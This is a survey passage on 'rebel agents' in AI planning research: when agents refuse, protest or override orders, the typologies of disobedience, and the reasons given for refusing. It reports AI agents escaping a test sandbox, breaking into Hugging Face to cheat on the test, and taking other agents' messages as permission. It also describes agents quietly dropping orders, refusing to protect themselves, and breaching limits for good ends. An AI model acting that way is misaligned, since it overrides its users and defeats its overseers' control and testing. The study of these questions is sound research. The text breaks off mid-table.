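# Types of AI Rebellion by Trigger, Target and Form of Expression

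## Goals, orders and agents that can refuse them

A rebel agent is an AI agent that can object to or reject goals or plans assigned to it, or challenge the behaviour or attitudes of other agents. The term comes from researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that deals with programs that work out their own courses of action. Most of their examples are modest, such as a simulated drone that will not enter a hazard zone, a game character that will not steal, or a gardening robot that leaves a weed alone because the herbicide would also kill the rare plant beside it. A compliant agent, by contrast, carries out its task without considering any reason against it.

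The main scheme for sorting such cases comes from *The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017). Aha worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, where Coman was a postdoctoral fellow. The scheme assumes a good deal about how planning programs handle goals. An agent can refuse a goal only if it represents the goal and has something to weigh against it, and the simplest planning programs have only the goal.

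### How a planning agent pursues a goal

A classical planning agent works from a description of the world and a list of actions it can take. The description at any one moment is called a state, and it is a set of facts. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) uses a simulated grid over which drones fly to assigned squares. A state there might include the facts that drone 5 is at square (10, 11) and that hazard zone 7 covers that square. An action is a function *a* that takes a state *s* and returns the next state *a*(*s*), or the empty set if the agent cannot perform the action in *s*. For example, the action "up" moves a drone from square (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − 1).

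A plan is a sequence of actions. The agent predicts where a plan leads by applying each action in turn, starting from the present state. Someone gives the agent a goal, which is a condition on the final state, and the agent searches for a plan whose final state meets it. If a drone is at (2, 3) and its goal is to be at (2, 1), the plan "up, up" achieves it.

The classical picture makes the strong simplifying assumptions that only the agent changes the world and that its goal stays fixed. Muñoz-Avila, Jaidee and colleagues (2010) noted in *Goal-Driven Autonomy with Case-Based Reasoning* that the vast majority of planning research presumed a static goal, given to the agent at the start. Such an agent can fail to find a plan, in which case it stops, but it has no means of refusing. It carries out any plan it finds, even one that crosses a hazard zone, unless a designer has written the hazard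 into the goal or the actions.

An agent can also form a plan through hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, which breaks a task into smaller tasks until only executable actions remain. It does this with methods. A method takes a state and a task and returns a list of smaller tasks, or the empty set if it does not apply in that state. In the drone simulation, two methods are enough to plan a journey of any length. When the destination is at least two squares away, the first replaces "reach the brown square" with a single step up followed by "reach the brown square" again. When the drone is next to its destination, the second replaces the task with one step onto the square. The planner repeats the first method until the second applies.

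The planner always works on the first task in its list. If that task is an action the drone can perform, the planner adds it to the plan. If it is compound, the planner tries the available methods in turn until one leads to a complete plan. In the online version, which Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo use, the drone performs each action as soon as the planner chooses it, observes the resulting state, and continues planning from there. The online version doesn't assume a static world, since hazard zones can vanish and reappear while the drone is in the air.

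Besides adding speed, the hierarchy records what each step in an HTN plan is for, because each step belongs to a larger task. The drone, for example, is moving down to reach the pink square. If moving down is a problem, the program can replace that step and keep the task.

### Agents that reason about their goals

Goal reasoning is an agent's ability to examine, choose, change or drop its own goals while it acts. A delivery robot uses it when it abandons a delivery to report a fire, but is only replanning when it takes another corridor because the first one is blocked.

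The best-known model of goal reasoning in this literature is goal-driven autonomy, which runs as a loop. Before each action, the agent forms an expectation of the state the action should produce. It then acts and compares the state it observes with the one it expected. If they differ, the agent has found a discrepancy and looks for an explanation, a hypothesis about the world that would account for it. The agent uses this explanation to formulate a new goal. Finally, it decides whether to pursue both the new goal and the old one, postpone one, or give up the old one.

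In the drone grid, for example, an ordinary move uses one energy point and a move into a hazard zone uses twenty. A drone running the loop would expect to lose one point, find that it had lost twenty, attribute the loss to a storm over the square, and adopt the goal of leaving the storm. The right goal depends on the explanation step. If the drone had instead traced the loss to a failing battery, the sensible goal would have been to land, since leaving the square would not have helped.

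In work on rebel agents, a "discrepancy" can be any mismatch between the state an agent observes or foresees and what it expects, wants or is permitted. *Rebel Agents That Adapt to Goal Expectation Failures* (Mohammad, Cox and Molineaux, 2020) deals with discrepancies in the goals themselves. Its agent expects a goal, once it is true, to stay true unless the agent or someone else undoes it. The agent works on a grid containing invasive weeds and endangered native plants, and its goals are to remove every weed and preserve every native plant. When it sprays a weed, the herbicide also reaches the neighbouring squares and kills a native plant, so a goal that had been true from the start becomes false.

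Where the agent goes from there depends on how its designers have divided up the work. Mohammad and colleagues built theirs on MIDCA, an open-source architecture that runs through a fixed cycle:

- perceive the surroundings;
- interpret the raw data, which includes detecting discrepancies;
- evaluate the current goals and drop any that the agent has achieved or can no longer achieve;
- intend, that is, select the goals to pursue now;
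- plan;
- act.

The agent detects the dead plant in the interpret phase, which gives it reason to reconsider its remaining spraying goals in the evaluate phase, before planning for them. An ordinary planner never reconsiders its goals, because it treats them all as settled.

A program that can drop a goal because of a storm can also refuse an order by dropping a goal that a person gave it. That person wanted the goal achieved, may not know why the program dropped it, and may insist that it be pursued. The goal-driven autonomy loop does not include this person, so Aha and Coman treat rebellion as a process separate from goal reasoning, though a designer can combine the two.

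### How the definition widened

The phrase "rebel agents" comes from work on computer games. According to the R-HTN paper by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, Coman and Héctor Muñoz-Avila coined it in a 2014 workshop paper. They wanted non-player characters, which are controlled by the game, to respond more sensibly to a player's commands. Many role-playing games assign these characters an alignment, a moral temperament such as "lawful good". Suppose the player orders a lawful good character to steal an item. In the 2014 work, a drama manager, a program that oversees the story, assesses whether the command conflicts with the character's own motivations, and the character can rebel by refusing a goal or plan that does.

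Mohammad and colleagues date the concept one year later, to a 2015 paper that Coman and Muñoz-Avila wrote with Kellen Gillespie. Muñoz-Avila co-wrote both papers, so his own dating is probably more reliable. The 2015 paper proposed rebel agents only within goal reasoning, so Aha and Coman set out to generalise it.

Aha and Coman's 2017 definition covers agents that can object to, or even reject, goals or courses of action assigned by another agent, human or artificial. It also covers agents that challenge the general attitudes or behaviour of other agents. An objection is now enough, so an agent that protests and then does the job anyway still qualifies. No order is needed, because the agent may be objecting to something the other agent is doing. The definition doesn't mention an inner motivation like a fictional character's. Aha and Coman say that a discrepancy between motivation and task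 usually triggers rebellion, but they use "motivation" loosely enough to include safety rules and the welfare of a team.

The effect is clearest in the existing systems that they count as rebels after the fact. Gregg-Smith and Mayol-Cuevas built a hand-held tool that can refuse to carry out an action that violates the task specification. Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton designed an agent that models what a human partner has in mind to decide whether to tell the partner that he or she is departing from expected behaviour. Neither would have fitted comfortably under the 2014 idea, because the tool has no character to stay true to and the agent isn't refusing anything when it speaks up about its partner's behaviour.

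"Rebellion" is a strong word for a tool that resists a movement of the hand, and Aha and Coman concede that some readers will find it too strong. They keep it as an umbrella term for reluctance, protest, refusal, rejection of tasks and similar attitudes. Not everyone in the field is happy with such a broad term. In *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) warn against conflating behaviour that merely fails to conform with true disobedience.

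A year later, Coman and Aha (2018) restated the definition in *AI Magazine*. *AI Rebel Agents* defines a rebel agent as one that can oppose goals or plans assigned to it, or the behaviour or attitudes of other agents. The verb "oppose" replaces "object to", "reject" and "challenge", but the scope is the same. Mohammad and colleagues (2020) repeat the definition almost unchanged, although their gardening robot uses only a small part of it. The robot turns down goals and informs the human, but never objects to anything the human does.

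The most recent version extends the idea to agents that keep the user's goal. Earlier rebel agents built on goal-driven autonomy respond to a discrepancy by generating a new goal. The adaptive agent that Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo describe instead looks for another way to reach the user's goal while respecting its directives. A directive is a built-in test that marks certain states as forbidden, such as any state where the drone is inside a hazard zone. A drone that reaches its destination by a detour the user did not expect therefore also counts as a rebel agent. This kind of rebellion is harder to notice than the 2014 character's refusal of the player.

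### The other party

Aha and Coman call the agent that a rebel agent rebels against the Interactor. The Interactor may be a human or another program, and it can be a commander, an operator, or a teammate with no power to give orders. The neutral term is sensible because "user" or "master" would exclude the teammate, and "opponent" would misdescribe the usual relationship, in which the rebel agent has to collaborate with the Interactor and shares some or all of its goals.

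A rebel agent therefore has the potential to rebel, but whether it ever does depends on conditions inside and outside it. Aha and Coman say that such an agent is generally not in a rebelling state by default. In a plot where no native plant grows near a weed, the gardening robot would spray every weed it was sent to spray. An observer could not tell it from a compliant agent, but it would still be a rebel agent.

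### Seven episodes in the life of Cara

To show what they mean by rebellion, Aha and Coman begin with a person. Cara appears at seven points in her life, each time at odds with somebody and each time, they argue, for a defensible purpose, ranging from personal development to social justice. Their numbering has become a handy way of referring to types of case:

1. As a small child, visibly angry, Cara says "no" to a request from her parents.
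2. As an actor in a high-school film project, she argues with the director about how she should deliver her lines.
3. In college, she takes part in a variant of Solomon Asch's line experiment, a classic psychological test of conformity, and does not go along with the majority's wrong answer.
4. Early in her career, she says that she would rather not take a new position in the same company, because she would learn little from it.
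5. As an established engineer, she refuses to go on with a project unless her supervisor delays the release so that somebody can fix a flaw which could endanger users' lives.
6. As a teammate, she refuses a task that she believes would put too much strain on her long-time collaborators.
7. As the leader of a protest campaign, she stands up for the rights of a social group to which she feels she belongs, against a group that she sees as dominant.

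Aha and Coman assume that Cara explains herself and negotiates wherever she can. They then make her an AI agent, with her name short for "Collaborative Autonomous Rebel Agent", and change nothing else. They observe that the popular story about her immediately becomes a chilling version of episode 7, the robot uprising, and that the other six episodes are forgotten.

Episode 5 applies easily to machines, since a program can check a task against a safety rule. Episode 1 is much harder to apply, and Aha and Coman ask what protest in support of identity development would mean for an AI agent. They also admit that all seven episodes assume a rather human-like agent in human-like relationships, and that some forms of machine rebellion may resemble nothing in Cara's life. They use the episodes to derive three dimensions for classifying rebellions, which they call expression, focus and interaction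 initiation.

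## What counts as rebellion and what does not

Machines fail to carry out orders for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with rebellion. A drone that stays on the ground may be refusing to fly, or its radio may be broken, or it may have misread its destination. These cases look the same from outside, so telling them apart requires finding out what happened inside the program.

Taken together, the papers that try to draw this line ask for four things. When an agent departs from an order, the departure is rebellion if:

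- the agent took in the order;
- the agent could have carried it out;
- the agent represents a reason against carrying it out;
- the agent departs from the order because of that reason.

Suppose a user orders a simulated drone to fly straight ahead, and the next square lies in a hazard zone. The drone has the order in its task list and could enter the zone, though doing so would use energy. Its directive forbids the predicted state, so the program chooses another action. This meets all four conditions for rebellion. If the radio had lost the order, or a wall had stood in the way, the drone would also have stayed out of the zone, but without rebelling. It also wouldn't be rebellion if a motor fault pushed the drone aside just before the program checked its directive. The drone would have had a reason to turn away, but the fault would have caused the turn.

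The reason can be as simple as this directive. The agent need not have feelings about the order or know why the directive exists.

### Only an agent that can obey can disobey

Arnold and colleagues distinguish common figurative uses of "disobedience", as when a driver complains that the car won't listen, from uses that imply agency in a deeper sense. They reserve "true disobedience" for an action that presupposes some understanding of the instruction it violates. An instruction that a machine can't understand has no effect on what the machine does, so the machine can neither obey nor disobey it, even if its behaviour happens to match the instruction.

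They call it potentially hazardous to confuse a fault with a refusal. Engineers who mistake a misheard command for a refusal will look for a motive when they should be fixing the speech recogniser. The opposite mistake is worse, because they may remove the safety check that caused the refusal.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adopts the requirement and builds it into a scale of autonomy. At the bottom are machines such as a factory arm that repeats a fixed sequence of movements even when the part it should pick up is missing. Such a machine can't override a command, but it can misinterpret one, and an outside observer may then think it is rebelling.

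How much understanding an agent needs is less clear. The drone's planner represents the order as a symbol that it can break into smaller tasks, and it can detect when the task is complete. That is enough for the program to distinguish doing what the user ordered from doing something else, but it has no representation of why anybody would want a drone on the brown square. Anyone who thinks disobedience requires a grasp of the user's purposes will say that the drone doesn't qualify.

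Aha and Coman (2017) do not require an AI to violate an instruction for its behavior to count as rebellion. Cara's protest campaign in episode 7 violates nobody's instruction, so it is rebellion under their umbrella term but not disobedience in the sense that Arnold and colleagues defend. The two positions are compatible if disobedience is one kind of rebellion.

The terms "non-conforming" and "non-conformity" are easy to confuse. The "non-conforming" behaviour that Arnold and colleagues set aside is behaviour that merely fails to match what somebody wanted, whatever the cause. "Non-conformity" in the 2017 framework means refusing, without being asked anything, to adjust one's behaviour to fit in. When Cara gives her own answer in the line experiment, her choice is as deliberate as any refusal, because she knows what the majority said and has a reason to differ.

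### Rebellion or non-compliance

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, prefer to talk about compliance rather than rebellion because they study only machines that refuse an explicit command. They also want to allow refusals that don't come from a machine's own motivation. This second reason counts against the 2014 idea of a rebel agent, but only weakly against Aha and Coman's wider definition. The first reason does apply to that definition, since a word that also covers protest campaigns isn't much help to someone designing a robot that must sometimes turn down a request.

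"Non-compliance" is also ambiguous. Aha and Coman use it for one type of rebellion, in which an agent rejects a request to change its own behaviour. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues use it for any failure to acknowledge or execute a user's command, whatever the cause, including a malfunction. They point out that a non-compliant machine is easy to build, because one that never responds to anybody would count.

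They are interested in deliberate non-compliance, which requires a machine that can execute commands and can reason about a command instead of simply reacting to it. They add that a responsible machine gives its reasons and that people should be able to override some refusals. Those are requirements for refusing well, so an agent that doesn't explain its reason has still refused.

The term "non-compliance" is useful when nobody can check why a model failed to follow an instruction, because it leaves the cause open. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) deals with agents built on language models, which take their standing instructions from a text called the system prompt. In one of its examples, a model has instructions to use a calculator tool but does simple arithmetic in its own text instead. The paper suggests that the model may be treating the tool as unnecessary and saving time, but the missing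 tool call is equally consistent with a model that lost track of the instruction. Calling the behavior "willful" is therefore a guess about the cause, whereas "non-compliance" is accurate under either explanation.

### Breaking a rule and refusing an order

An order comes from a particular person on a particular occasion, while a norm, such as a speed limit, is a general rule about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden in a given situation. A robot taxi that refuses a passenger's demand for an illegal U-turn disobeys an order but follows a norm.

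Norms and user requests also call for different reasoning, as Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues note. Norms rest on values or reasons, and some authority monitors violations and punishes them. An agent can therefore consider a norm's purpose and the consequences of breaking it. A user doesn't have to justify a request and has few ways to punish a machine that ignores it.

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines disobedience as the intentional violation of a norm. It contrasts norms with constraints, which make the forbidden action impossible. A car whose engine can't exceed 50 km/h isn't obeying a 50 km/h limit in any interesting sense, because it couldn't do otherwise. A violation is unintentional if, for example, the agent didn't know that a norm applied.

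One typology divides disobedience into four types according to how the agent defends itself, whether it wants to be seen, and how it regards punishment. A justification is a reason why the agent should not be punished, an explanation describes how the violation happened, and an excuse shows that obeying was outside the agent's control.

| Violation | Example | Defence | Being seen | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
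| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | No justification | Tries to avoid it | Tries to avoid it |
| Norm exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | Justification | Doesn't mind | Expects none |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post images that a platform bans, to get the rule changed | Explanation | Wants it | Accepts it |
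| Trolling | A car always speeds, to show that its owner can afford the fines | None | Wants it | Wants it |
| Unintentional violation | An agent breaks a rule that it didn't know about | Excuse | Doesn't mind | Hopes to avoid it |

This scheme covers refusals of orders because "obey the human's requests" can itself be a norm. A robot guide dog that won't lead its owner in front of a car violates that norm and counts as a norm exception. An agent that protests and then obeys violates no norm, so the scheme excludes it. The car in the trolling example breaks the speed limit, but it would be strange to call it a rebel because it is presumably doing what its owner wants.

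The scheme also has trouble with intention, which is supposed to separate disobedience from other violations. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues describe an institution that can't look inside the agent and has to rely on evidence and the agent's own account. It classes a violation as unintentional only if the agent offers an excuse that holds up, and any violation that fits no other class is treated as direct disobedience. The institution tries to fill in missing information before it reaches that default, but a robot that breaks a rule because a sensor has failed may still be classed as disobedient if it can't report the failure. That may be a reasonable policy for a traffic authority, which wants operators to keep good records, but it contradicts the definition of disobedience as intentional.

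### Hard cases

The four conditions exclude a plain malfunction, because a robot with a jammed gripper has no reason to refuse to fetch anything. A refusal caused by a malfunction can still be rebellion. Suppose a drone's faulty sensor detects a storm where there is none, and the drone refuses to fly into it. The drone understood the order, could have obeyed, and refused because its directive forbids flying into storms, so it rebelled for a false reason. The sensor was faulty, but the part of the program that refuses orders was working properly.

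Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues include among their examples of deliberate non-compliance a robot that refuses to bring a sandwich because its battery is empty. But they also say that such a machine has no real choice, and they require only an account from it, meaning a trace of what it tried and observed. From machines that refuse on other grounds they require a justification, which must also show why no other decision was possible. A refusal requires that the machine could have obeyed, so the robot with the empty battery is only reporting its status when it says "I can't".

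Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues describe a robot whose battery is low but not empty. Its owner, who has already had two beers, asks for another. The robot goes to its charging station instead, and the owner may be too drunk to notice. They class this as direct disobedience, because the robot could have brought the beer. In practice, the line between being unable to obey and disobeying depends on the designer. If the software treats a 20 per cent charge as empty, the robot will say it can't do things that it could do.

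An agent that replans around a blocked road isn't rebelling, because it can't use the road and doesn't object to the order. The case is harder when the road is open but dangerous. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues count their detouring drone as a rebel and compare it with a guide dog that refuses an unsafe command, a standard example of what human-factors researchers call intelligent disobedience. The comparison fits if the drone's user prescribed the route, because the drone, like the dog, then refuses what it was ordered to do. If the user only named a destination, the drone has violated no instruction and has just chosen a route the user didn't foresee.

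Mirsky has a better example of rebellion over a route. A guide robot could safely take the next turn its handler requests, but it predicts that the route will lead to a crossing the handler can't safely navigate, so it proposes a different way. The robot openly objects to the plan before anything has gone wrong. This is rebellion in the 2017 sense even though the robot hasn't yet disobeyed.

In a 1990 paper on intention, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque describe a robot whose owner asks it for a beer. The robot says "OK, boss" but never brings one. When the owner complains, it explains that it did intend to fetch the beer but then decided to do something else. The robot clearly understood the order, and nothing suggests that it couldn't have obeyed, but the story doesn't say why it changed its mind. If it weighed the order against something that mattered more, it rebelled and hid this by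 saying "OK". If it dropped the order when another goal came up, as a goal-reasoning program might, it was unreliable rather than rebellious. The owner sends it back to the manufacturer for lack of commitment, which fits the second reading.

Some agents pursue their task but exceed its limits. Mirsky imagines a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire, and counts this as disobedience because the robot rejects a constraint for a good reason.

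An incident from July 2026 is harder to classify. During an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the agents' instructions allowed only one way of solving each task. It concluded that the agents recognised the break-in as out of scope and joined in anyway, because they expected it to help them cheat on the test and were inclined to help one another. METR relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts and warns that they make errors, but if its account is right, this was an intentional violation. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, but the agents could have kept to the limit by giving up, so "disobedience" seems correct. "Rebellion" fits less well, because the agents didn't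 dispute the task or the limit and were still trying to pass the test. Some also took messages from other agents as permission, which makes it less clear whose orders they thought they were following. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* objects to the word "rogue" on the ground that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and set tasks with no answer, but the agents could have disobeyed even if OpenAI is to blame. "Rebellion" best fits the agents that, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), declined to take part, because they refused to go along with the other agents and some of them gave ethical reasons.

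## The reasons an agent may rebel

An agent can have a reason against an order and still obey. Cara might think a task is too much for her teammates but accept it anyway because she expects her manager to ignore any protest. Aha and Coman therefore distinguish two kinds of factor. A motivating factor gives the agent its main drive to rebel, such as Cara's concern for her teammates. A supporting factor helps determine whether and how the agent rebels.

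Efficacy, an individual's expectation that rebelling will have the desired effect, is an example of a supporting factor. Psychologists who study protest have found that it often plays this role in people. In a machine, it could be an estimated probability. A robot that sees its partner about to back into something might call out if the partner is close enough to hear, and otherwise stop moving. Efficacy can't start a rebellion by itself, because even an agent certain of success needs something to object to.

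Some factors can be either motivating or supporting. Anger at an order may drive a protest, whereas an estimate of the Interactor's mood only helps the agent choose when to protest. Aha and Coman say that trust and distrust can also play either role.

The 2018 version of the framework adds inhibiting factors to the motivating and supporting factors that an agent assesses before it rebels, according to Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues' summary of Coman and Aha. An inhibiting factor presumably counts against rebelling, as the risk of spoiling a long collaboration would. A designer could have entered that risk in the 2017 scheme as a supporting factor with a negative weight, so the addition may change little in the calculation, but it does make the designer consider what should hold the agent back.

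### Differences in information

A conflict between an agent's motivation and its task may trigger a rebellion, but Aha and Coman attribute most rebellions to an underlying difference between what the agent knows and what the Interactor knows.

*Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* (Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple case. A robot helping a person carry a box through a warehouse sees a dangerous obstacle behind the person. It stops and warns them, even though its goal is to move the box. *The Ideal Rebellion* (Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues, 2018) isolates the effect of information better, using a simulation in which drones face the gardening robot's problem of weeds growing beside endangered plants. When a drone can't see an endangered plant within range of its spray, another drone that can see the plant tells it, and the first drone may then refuse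 to spray. Its order and preferences haven't changed, so the new information alone accounts for the refusal.

However, Aha and Coman also count subjective matters as information, including the agent's own motivation, its memories, and what it knows of its teammates' strengths and needs. This makes the claim much weaker. Suppose someone asks an assistant to send phishing emails, and it refuses because that would be wrong. The user knows what phishing is, and the only thing he didn't know is that the assistant objects. If that counts as a difference in information, almost every disagreement stems from one.

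Rebellions differ in whether telling the Interactor the agent's reason would end the dispute. In the warehouse it would, since the person doesn't want to fall over the obstacle either. Dannenhauer and colleagues also describe a delivery drone that takes a longer route to avoid flying over water, which it considers dangerous, surprising an operator who expected a direct flight. Even after the drone explains its preference, the operator may still want the direct flight next time.

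Sometimes the Interactor has the information but doesn't use it. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues cite experiments in which users failed to steer drones around dangerous areas, partly because they had several drones to control and other work to do, such as positioning agents for an aerial photograph. A drone that refuses to enter such an area makes up for its user's lapse of attention, and may have no information that was unavailable to the user.

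### Motives that make sense for a machine

Aha and Coman offer five motivating factors as examples, because AI agents, unlike people, don't all share one general cognitive architecture, and what can motivate an agent depends on its design and purpose.

Ethics and safety, Cara's motive in episode 5, is the easiest factor to apply to machines. It also covers attempts to dissuade people from wrongdoing, such as the "ethical nudges" that Borenstein and Arkin have explored for robots.

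An agent may rebel out of team solidarity and trust, as Cara does in episode 6 when she refuses a task on her colleagues' behalf. A robot could do the same if it had a record of how much work each teammate had already done. Aha and Coman add that solidarity sometimes means refusing the teammates themselves. Refusing strains trust but can also increase it, as in episode 5, where Cara's refusal adds to her standing as an expert.

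Believability is the reason from episode 2, the argument with the film director, and it is less clear whether this reason belongs to the agent or its designer. A lawful good game character refuses to steal because theft conflicts with its alignment, while believability is the designer's reason for building a character that refuses. An AI actor that disputes its character's arc with the drama manager is closer to Cara's position, because it could object that the scene is unconvincing. Aha and Coman also hope that an agent which asserts itself will encourage people to take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, treating it as a rational agent with beliefs, desires and goals. They cite studies in which taking this stance towards AI collaborators improved people's cognitive performance on shared tasks, but the idea that refusals encourage the stance is their own conjecture.

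Self-actualization corresponds to episode 4, in which Cara would rather not take a job that would teach her little. For a machine, Aha and Coman describe an objection that a task doesn't play to the agent's strengths or isn't a valuable chance to learn. A robot with a model of its own abilities could sensibly object about its strengths by pointing out that another robot would do the job better. The objection about learning requires an agent that has learning as a goal. Researchers have built such agents, but a household that wants its floor mopped gains nothing from a robot that objects because it would learn little. The objection is more reasonable for a robot that will work with the same people for years, since they benefit from what it learns.

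Social justice is the hardest reason to apply to an AI agent. In episode 7 Cara campaigns for her own group, but a machine doing the same brings to mind a robot uprising. Aha and Coman suggest that the agent might instead identify or sympathise with a human group, possibly a minority, and support its protest. They put "identify" and "sympathise" in quotation marks. They don't explain how the agent would choose which group to support. If its designer chooses the group, the agent is taking part in the designer's campaign.

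Episodes 1 and 3 have no factor of their own in this list. Small children go through a phase of saying no that helps them develop an identity, but Aha and Coman note that Cara doesn't know this when she says no, so identity development is a benefit of her rebellion and can't be her reason for it. Episode 3 is much easier to apply to AI. Cara says what she believes to be true when the majority says otherwise, and a program could do the same when its reading of an image differs from that of several other programs. The 2018 paper covers this case by listing diverse points of view among the purposes of rebel agents, along with ethics, safety and the correct execution of tasks.

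Some of these motives benefit the Interactor and others don't. In *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) draw this distinction for a robot that replaces a guide dog. The robot is supposed to be an extension of its handler's wishes, whereas a rebel agent in general may have egoistic motives. These can partly overlap with the handler's, as when a robot detours for fuel so that it can work longer. They can also be adversarial, or simply unrelated, as when a robot uses its sensors to gather research data. Mirsky and Stone accept only motives that serve the handler as grounds for intelligent disobedience.

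A guide robot may also depart from its user's instructions for reasons other than preventing accidents. Mirsky and Stone's examples include a smart cane that directs its user to another route when the chosen one is blocked. In her later paper, Mirsky derives such behaviour from an agent's "persistent mission", the objectives it is inherently meant to achieve. For example, medical software has a mission to keep patients well, so it should alert a physician who seems to have prescribed the wrong dose. On this account, an agent can rebel without any motive beyond the job it was built for, because a single order can conflict with that job.

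### Five tests for accepting an order

Another way to find the reasons for refusing is to ask what must be true before a robot should say yes. People refuse requests for reasons that range from inability to moral qualms, but most robots could only refuse because they lacked the knowledge or the ability. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, set out to cover the whole range. They borrow from the theory of conversation, which separates understanding what a speaker wants from agreeing to do it. For a robot to agree, five "felicity conditions" must hold. In order, the robot asks:

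1. Knowledge: do I know how to do this?
2. Capacity: am I physically able to do it now, and am I normally able to?
3. Goal priority and timing: am I able to do it right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does my social role oblige me to do it?
5. Normative permissibility: would doing it violate any normative principle?

They work out the last two in most detail and combine them in one rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

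Here α is the robot and φ is the result somebody wants. The rule makes φ a goal of the robot if the robot is obligated to bring φ about and does not have permission to leave it undone. The obligation comes from the speaker's role. A supervisor can oblige the robot to pursue any goal except those reserved for an administrator. The permission comes from a safety principle that lets any agent decline a goal that could harm an agent, and the robot counts as an agent.

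Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the mechanism on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. A person told the robot to walk forward while it stood near the edge of a surface. It had a script for moving one metre, so it passed the test of knowledge. It could walk, and nothing else competed for its time. The speaker was its superior, and walking was not a reserved goal. The robot had no information about a hazard, so it found nothing impermissible and adopted the goal. The script then turned on the robot's sonar, which detected no support ahead, and the goal failed. The robot replied, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead."

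When the person repeated the command, the robot already believed that the support was missing. It inferred that walking was unsafe because walking might harm it, so the command failed the fifth test and the robot objected on safety grounds. The person promised to catch it. The safety rule allows exceptions, and the promise counted as one, so the robot agreed and walked.

The other tests would have produced different refusals. Without a script for walking, the robot would have said that it didn't know how. Briggs and Scheutz also demonstrated a robot refusing because the speaker lacked the right social relationship to it. They note that a robot that doesn't know how to do a task, but is able to learn, should also consider whether it could learn the task, from whom, and how long that would take.

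Dannenhauer and colleagues object that the tests include no measure of cost, so an agent cannot reject a goal for being far more costly or risky than the human assumed. This is a real gap, particularly for planning agents, which can estimate a plan's cost. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues say that Briggs and Scheutz overlook requests that interfere with the robot's own schedule. This criticism seems unfair to the list of tests, since the third concerns priority and timing, but it is partly justified for the worked-out rules, which deal with role and safety.

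### Ten refusals and their grounds

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues start from cases instead of tests. They give ten examples of deliberate non-compliance, each with a label:

1. Safety: a robot guide dog won't go forward on a green light because a driver is running the red.
2. Priority: a nurse robot ignores a request for water because another patient is showing signs of cardiac arrest.
3. Unavailability: an assistant doesn't bring a sandwich because its battery is empty.
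4. Inability: an assistant doesn't bring a sandwich because there is no food in the house.
5. Emergency: a taxi won't make an illegal U-turn for a passenger who needs to get to hospital, and the passenger forces it to.
6. Robot safety: a taxi won't leave the road, which would be safe for the passenger but would damage the vehicle.
7. Lawfulness: a taxi won't make an illegal U-turn even though the street is empty and nobody is watching.
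8. Conscientious objection: an assistant won't prepare and send phishing emails.
9. Clash of autonomy: an assistant won't bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic.
10. Not my job: a cleaning robot leaves a spill because the schedule gives that floor to another robot.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues class examples 1 to 4 as objective, meaning that there is evidence that refusing is necessary. Examples 5 to 9 are normative, because the machine is following a legal or ethical norm that justifies its refusal. Example 10 is practical, because it is more efficient for the robot to stick to its own work. These categories resemble the division into objective, subjective and practical reasons that others have traced to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. However, they don't include subjective reasons, which are based on an agent's beliefs and intentions, and "practical" here refers to efficiency,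 whereas Habermas meant justification in a social context.

This sorting isn't entirely convincing. A patient's failing heart is an objective fact, but the nurse robot also needs a norm that puts saving a life above relieving thirst. And it is hard to see which norm the taxi follows when it protects its own bodywork. Later in the same paper, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues use a better division into feasibility, safety, normative issues and efficiency, which puts damage to the machine under safety. They also recognise two forms of the priority reason. A machine may have something more important to do, or it may expect a more responsible agent to do the task.

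Preventing damage to the machine is the most disputed safety reason for rebelling. Mirsky and Stone point out that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics place obedience above a robot's survival, so a drone following those laws would have to fly into a wall if its operator steered it there. Many modern systems have built-in restrictions that protect the machine as well as the human. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a damaged machine can't protect anyone, but they also say that a driverless car should sacrifice itself to avoid hitting a pedestrian. They also ask who owns the machine. If the passenger owns the taxi, its refusal to go off-road protects his property against his wishes.

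### Comparing the lists

Dannenhauer and colleagues list six reasons, some of them drawn from the 2015 and 2017 papers. Differential information access means that the agent and its operator have different information, as in the case of the warehouse robot. Oversubscription arises when two teammates give an agent goals. For example, an agent whose supervisor has sent it to map an area may decline to help a colleague move an obstacle. Ethical conflict covers both absolute prohibitions and a preference for avoiding states with a low ethical score. An impasse occurs when the agent can't achieve a goal, for example because its battery is too low. A task violation occurs when a task would break one of the agent's general constraints or preferences, such as a rule against delivering packages outside a safe area. Safety covers cases such as a car that could meet a deadline only by driving dangerously.

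The table shows how the four lists correspond. "Ethical violation" includes breaking the law, and some entries appear twice because they combine reasons that other lists separate.

| Reason | Aha and Coman | Briggs and Scheutz | Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues | Dannenhauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical violation | Ethics and safety; social justice | Normative permissibility | Emergency; lawfulness; conscientious objection; clash of autonomy | Ethical conflict |
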